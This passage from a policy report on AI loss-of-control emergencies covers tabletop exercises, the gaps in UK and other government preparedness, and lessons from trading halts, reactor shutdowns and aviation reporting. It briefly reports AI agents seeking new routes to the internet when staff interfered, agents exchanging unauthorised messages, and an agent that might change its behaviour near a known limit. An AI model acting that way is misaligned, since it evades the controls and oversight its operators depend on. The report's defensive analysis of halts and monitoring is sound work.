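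In every run, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to reach the companies that ran them, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. After learning that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. In one run, players pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet connections they needed to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

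European officials had similar trouble responding to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues held one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed its developer. Restricting the model would have meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion, and the officials had to rely on the developer's own assessment of the risk. Then an open-weight model with the same abilities appeared, which made pressure on one developer much less effective.

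The participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all, and afterwards wanted thresholds for that decision agreed in advance. The scenario involved misuse rather than loss of control, but a cabinet would have to make the same decision in either case. Somani and colleagues had found the same lack of agreed thresholds a year earlier using a different method, which makes it one of the better-supported findings about preparedness.

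Less is known about how other groups made their decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises that included elements of a loss of control. One scenario, described in its *Responding to the Unknown*, began with ambiguous intelligence about an incident at a leading AI developer, then introduced signs of foreign interference. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about what losing control could mean. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

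Exercises are good at revealing missing plans. If experienced officials can't say whom they would call to shut down a fleet of robots, that is a weakness even if the scenario is unlikely. But an exercise cannot show how likely the crisis is, because the designers decided that it would happen. It also cannot show that a proposed shutdown would work, because nobody tries it on a real machine. The designers also settle facts that real officials would have to establish. RAND's players were told who was responsible after one simulated week, whereas investigators had to trace the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI themselves.

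RAND could learn more by changing one condition at a time between runs. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or have a written plan to criticise. If players with a plan still spent an hour arguing about attribution, the plan would need changing. Such comparisons need more than four runs, and preferably players who would do these jobs in a real crisis.

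### What governments have prepared

Official preparation for this kind of emergency is still limited. Drawing on experience with terrorism and pandemics, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) included loss of control among the threats the US government should prepare for. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's cybersecurity standards committee added preventing loss of control to its governance principles in 2025, but a principle does not specify whom to contact in an emergency.

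The UK illustrates the gap between research and readiness. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. The Centre also criticised the heavy reliance on companies' voluntary commitments, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

A member of parliament then asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in February 2026 that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That category is for long-term pressures, whereas a sudden loss of control would be an acute emergency. In March, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan answered a second question, about which mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government.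 According to Parallel Parliament, he described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment, and named no mechanism for coordination. One may exist without being public, but ministries would have to know about it to use it.

The government has since asked for views on its review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the national framework for crisis response (UK Government, 2026). The review would be a natural place to decide who can order a cloud company to disconnect an AI agent.

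Countries also need arrangements with one another. RAND's players wanted a back channel to China, and the incident channel Washington announced in September 2026 could become one. Chatham House proposes drafting commitments in advance for specific kinds of crisis, so that governments don't have to negotiate from scratch or wait for a treaty.

### Trading halts and a runaway program

Other industries have tested some of these ideas. Their experience can show that a safeguard worked and what it depended on, but engineers still have to check whether those conditions hold for AI agents.

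On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. US regulators later found that a large automated sale of futures had helped start the fall. The fall ended soon after a futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered because they required a 10% fall. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7%. In March 2020, the market reached that threshold on four days, and trading halted for 15 minutes each time.

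The five-second pause is good evidence that a halt can work before anybody understands the cause. But the threshold for triggering a halt has to be chosen carefully. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early twice. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the breaker could stop them. An AI agent could also change its behaviour near a limit it knows about.

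Exchanges also have the advantage that trading in a share passes through a few regulated venues, while copies of an agent may run on rented computers in many countries. If 20 hosting companies each independently have a 95% chance of obeying a halt within the hour, the chance that all 20 do so is only 36%. Some actions an agent might take, such as publishing confidential files, also can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades.

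The American trading firm Knight Capital had no effective circuit breaker when its trading system malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to update one of eight servers, which reactivated old software. In 45 minutes, that software made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, 97 internal emails had mentioned an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

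Nearly all of this applies to companies that use AI agents. They need a limit that software enforces, someone who must respond to each alert, and a way to stop everything without first diagnosing the fault. But Knight's program was easy to notice because it kept making the same mistake. It also did not look for another way to trade when staff interfered, unlike OpenAI's agents, which looked for new routes to the internet.

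### Reactor shutdown

Nuclear reactors have automatic systems that insert control rods within seconds when a measurement leaves its safe range. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods up, so the rods drop if the power fails. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers for AI to fail safely too, by disconnecting the AI system if the breaker stops working. This makes sense for an agent that orders office supplies, but an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation needs a safe way to hand over control before it is disconnected.

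Reactors often use several sensors and act when, say, two out of four agree. If each sensor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, two or more will give one at the same time only about 0.06% of the time. If each has an independent 1% chance of missing a real problem, the group will miss it about four times in a million. Companies could combine monitors for AI agents in the same way if the monitors are independent, which means they could not all run on the same model.

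Safeguards can also fail. In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the breakers that should have shut down a reactor automatically did not open, and an operator shut it down by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment as the breakers should have opened. An AI developer should therefore test its automatic halt separately from its manual one.

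A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in March 2011, three reactors shut down automatically during the earthquake. Their fuel was still producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, and it melted after the tsunami knocked out the cooling systems. Similarly, a hospital still needs oxygen after somebody stops the AI agent that orders it.

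The comparison with nuclear reactors is weakest on where to set safety limits. Engineers know from physics which reactor temperatures are dangerous, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI agent, which is one more reason to limit its permissions. A reactor also cannot copy itself or move to another country, as an AI agent might.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

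The United States set up a confidential reporting system soon afterwards. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have reported mistakes and near misses to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected around two million reports. Like reports of AI incidents, they help identify hazards but don't show how often those hazards occur.

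Like United in 1974, each AI developer sees only its own near misses. A similar system could take reports from an engineer who notices agents exchanging unauthorised messages but does not know which manager to tell. It would also cover events too minor to meet the legal definition of a critical incident. Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and whistleblower protections at AI developers.

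Protecting engineers from the regulator might not be enough. A pilot who reports a confusing chart reveals little about the airline, but an engineer who reports an agent's behaviour may reveal trade secrets, and would be easy to identify because only a few people could have written the report. The law would therefore have to protect the engineer from the employer as well. A reporting system for AI would also need to work faster than aviation's. Airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, so an old warning is still useful, but an AI developer may replace a model within months and train the same fault into the next one.
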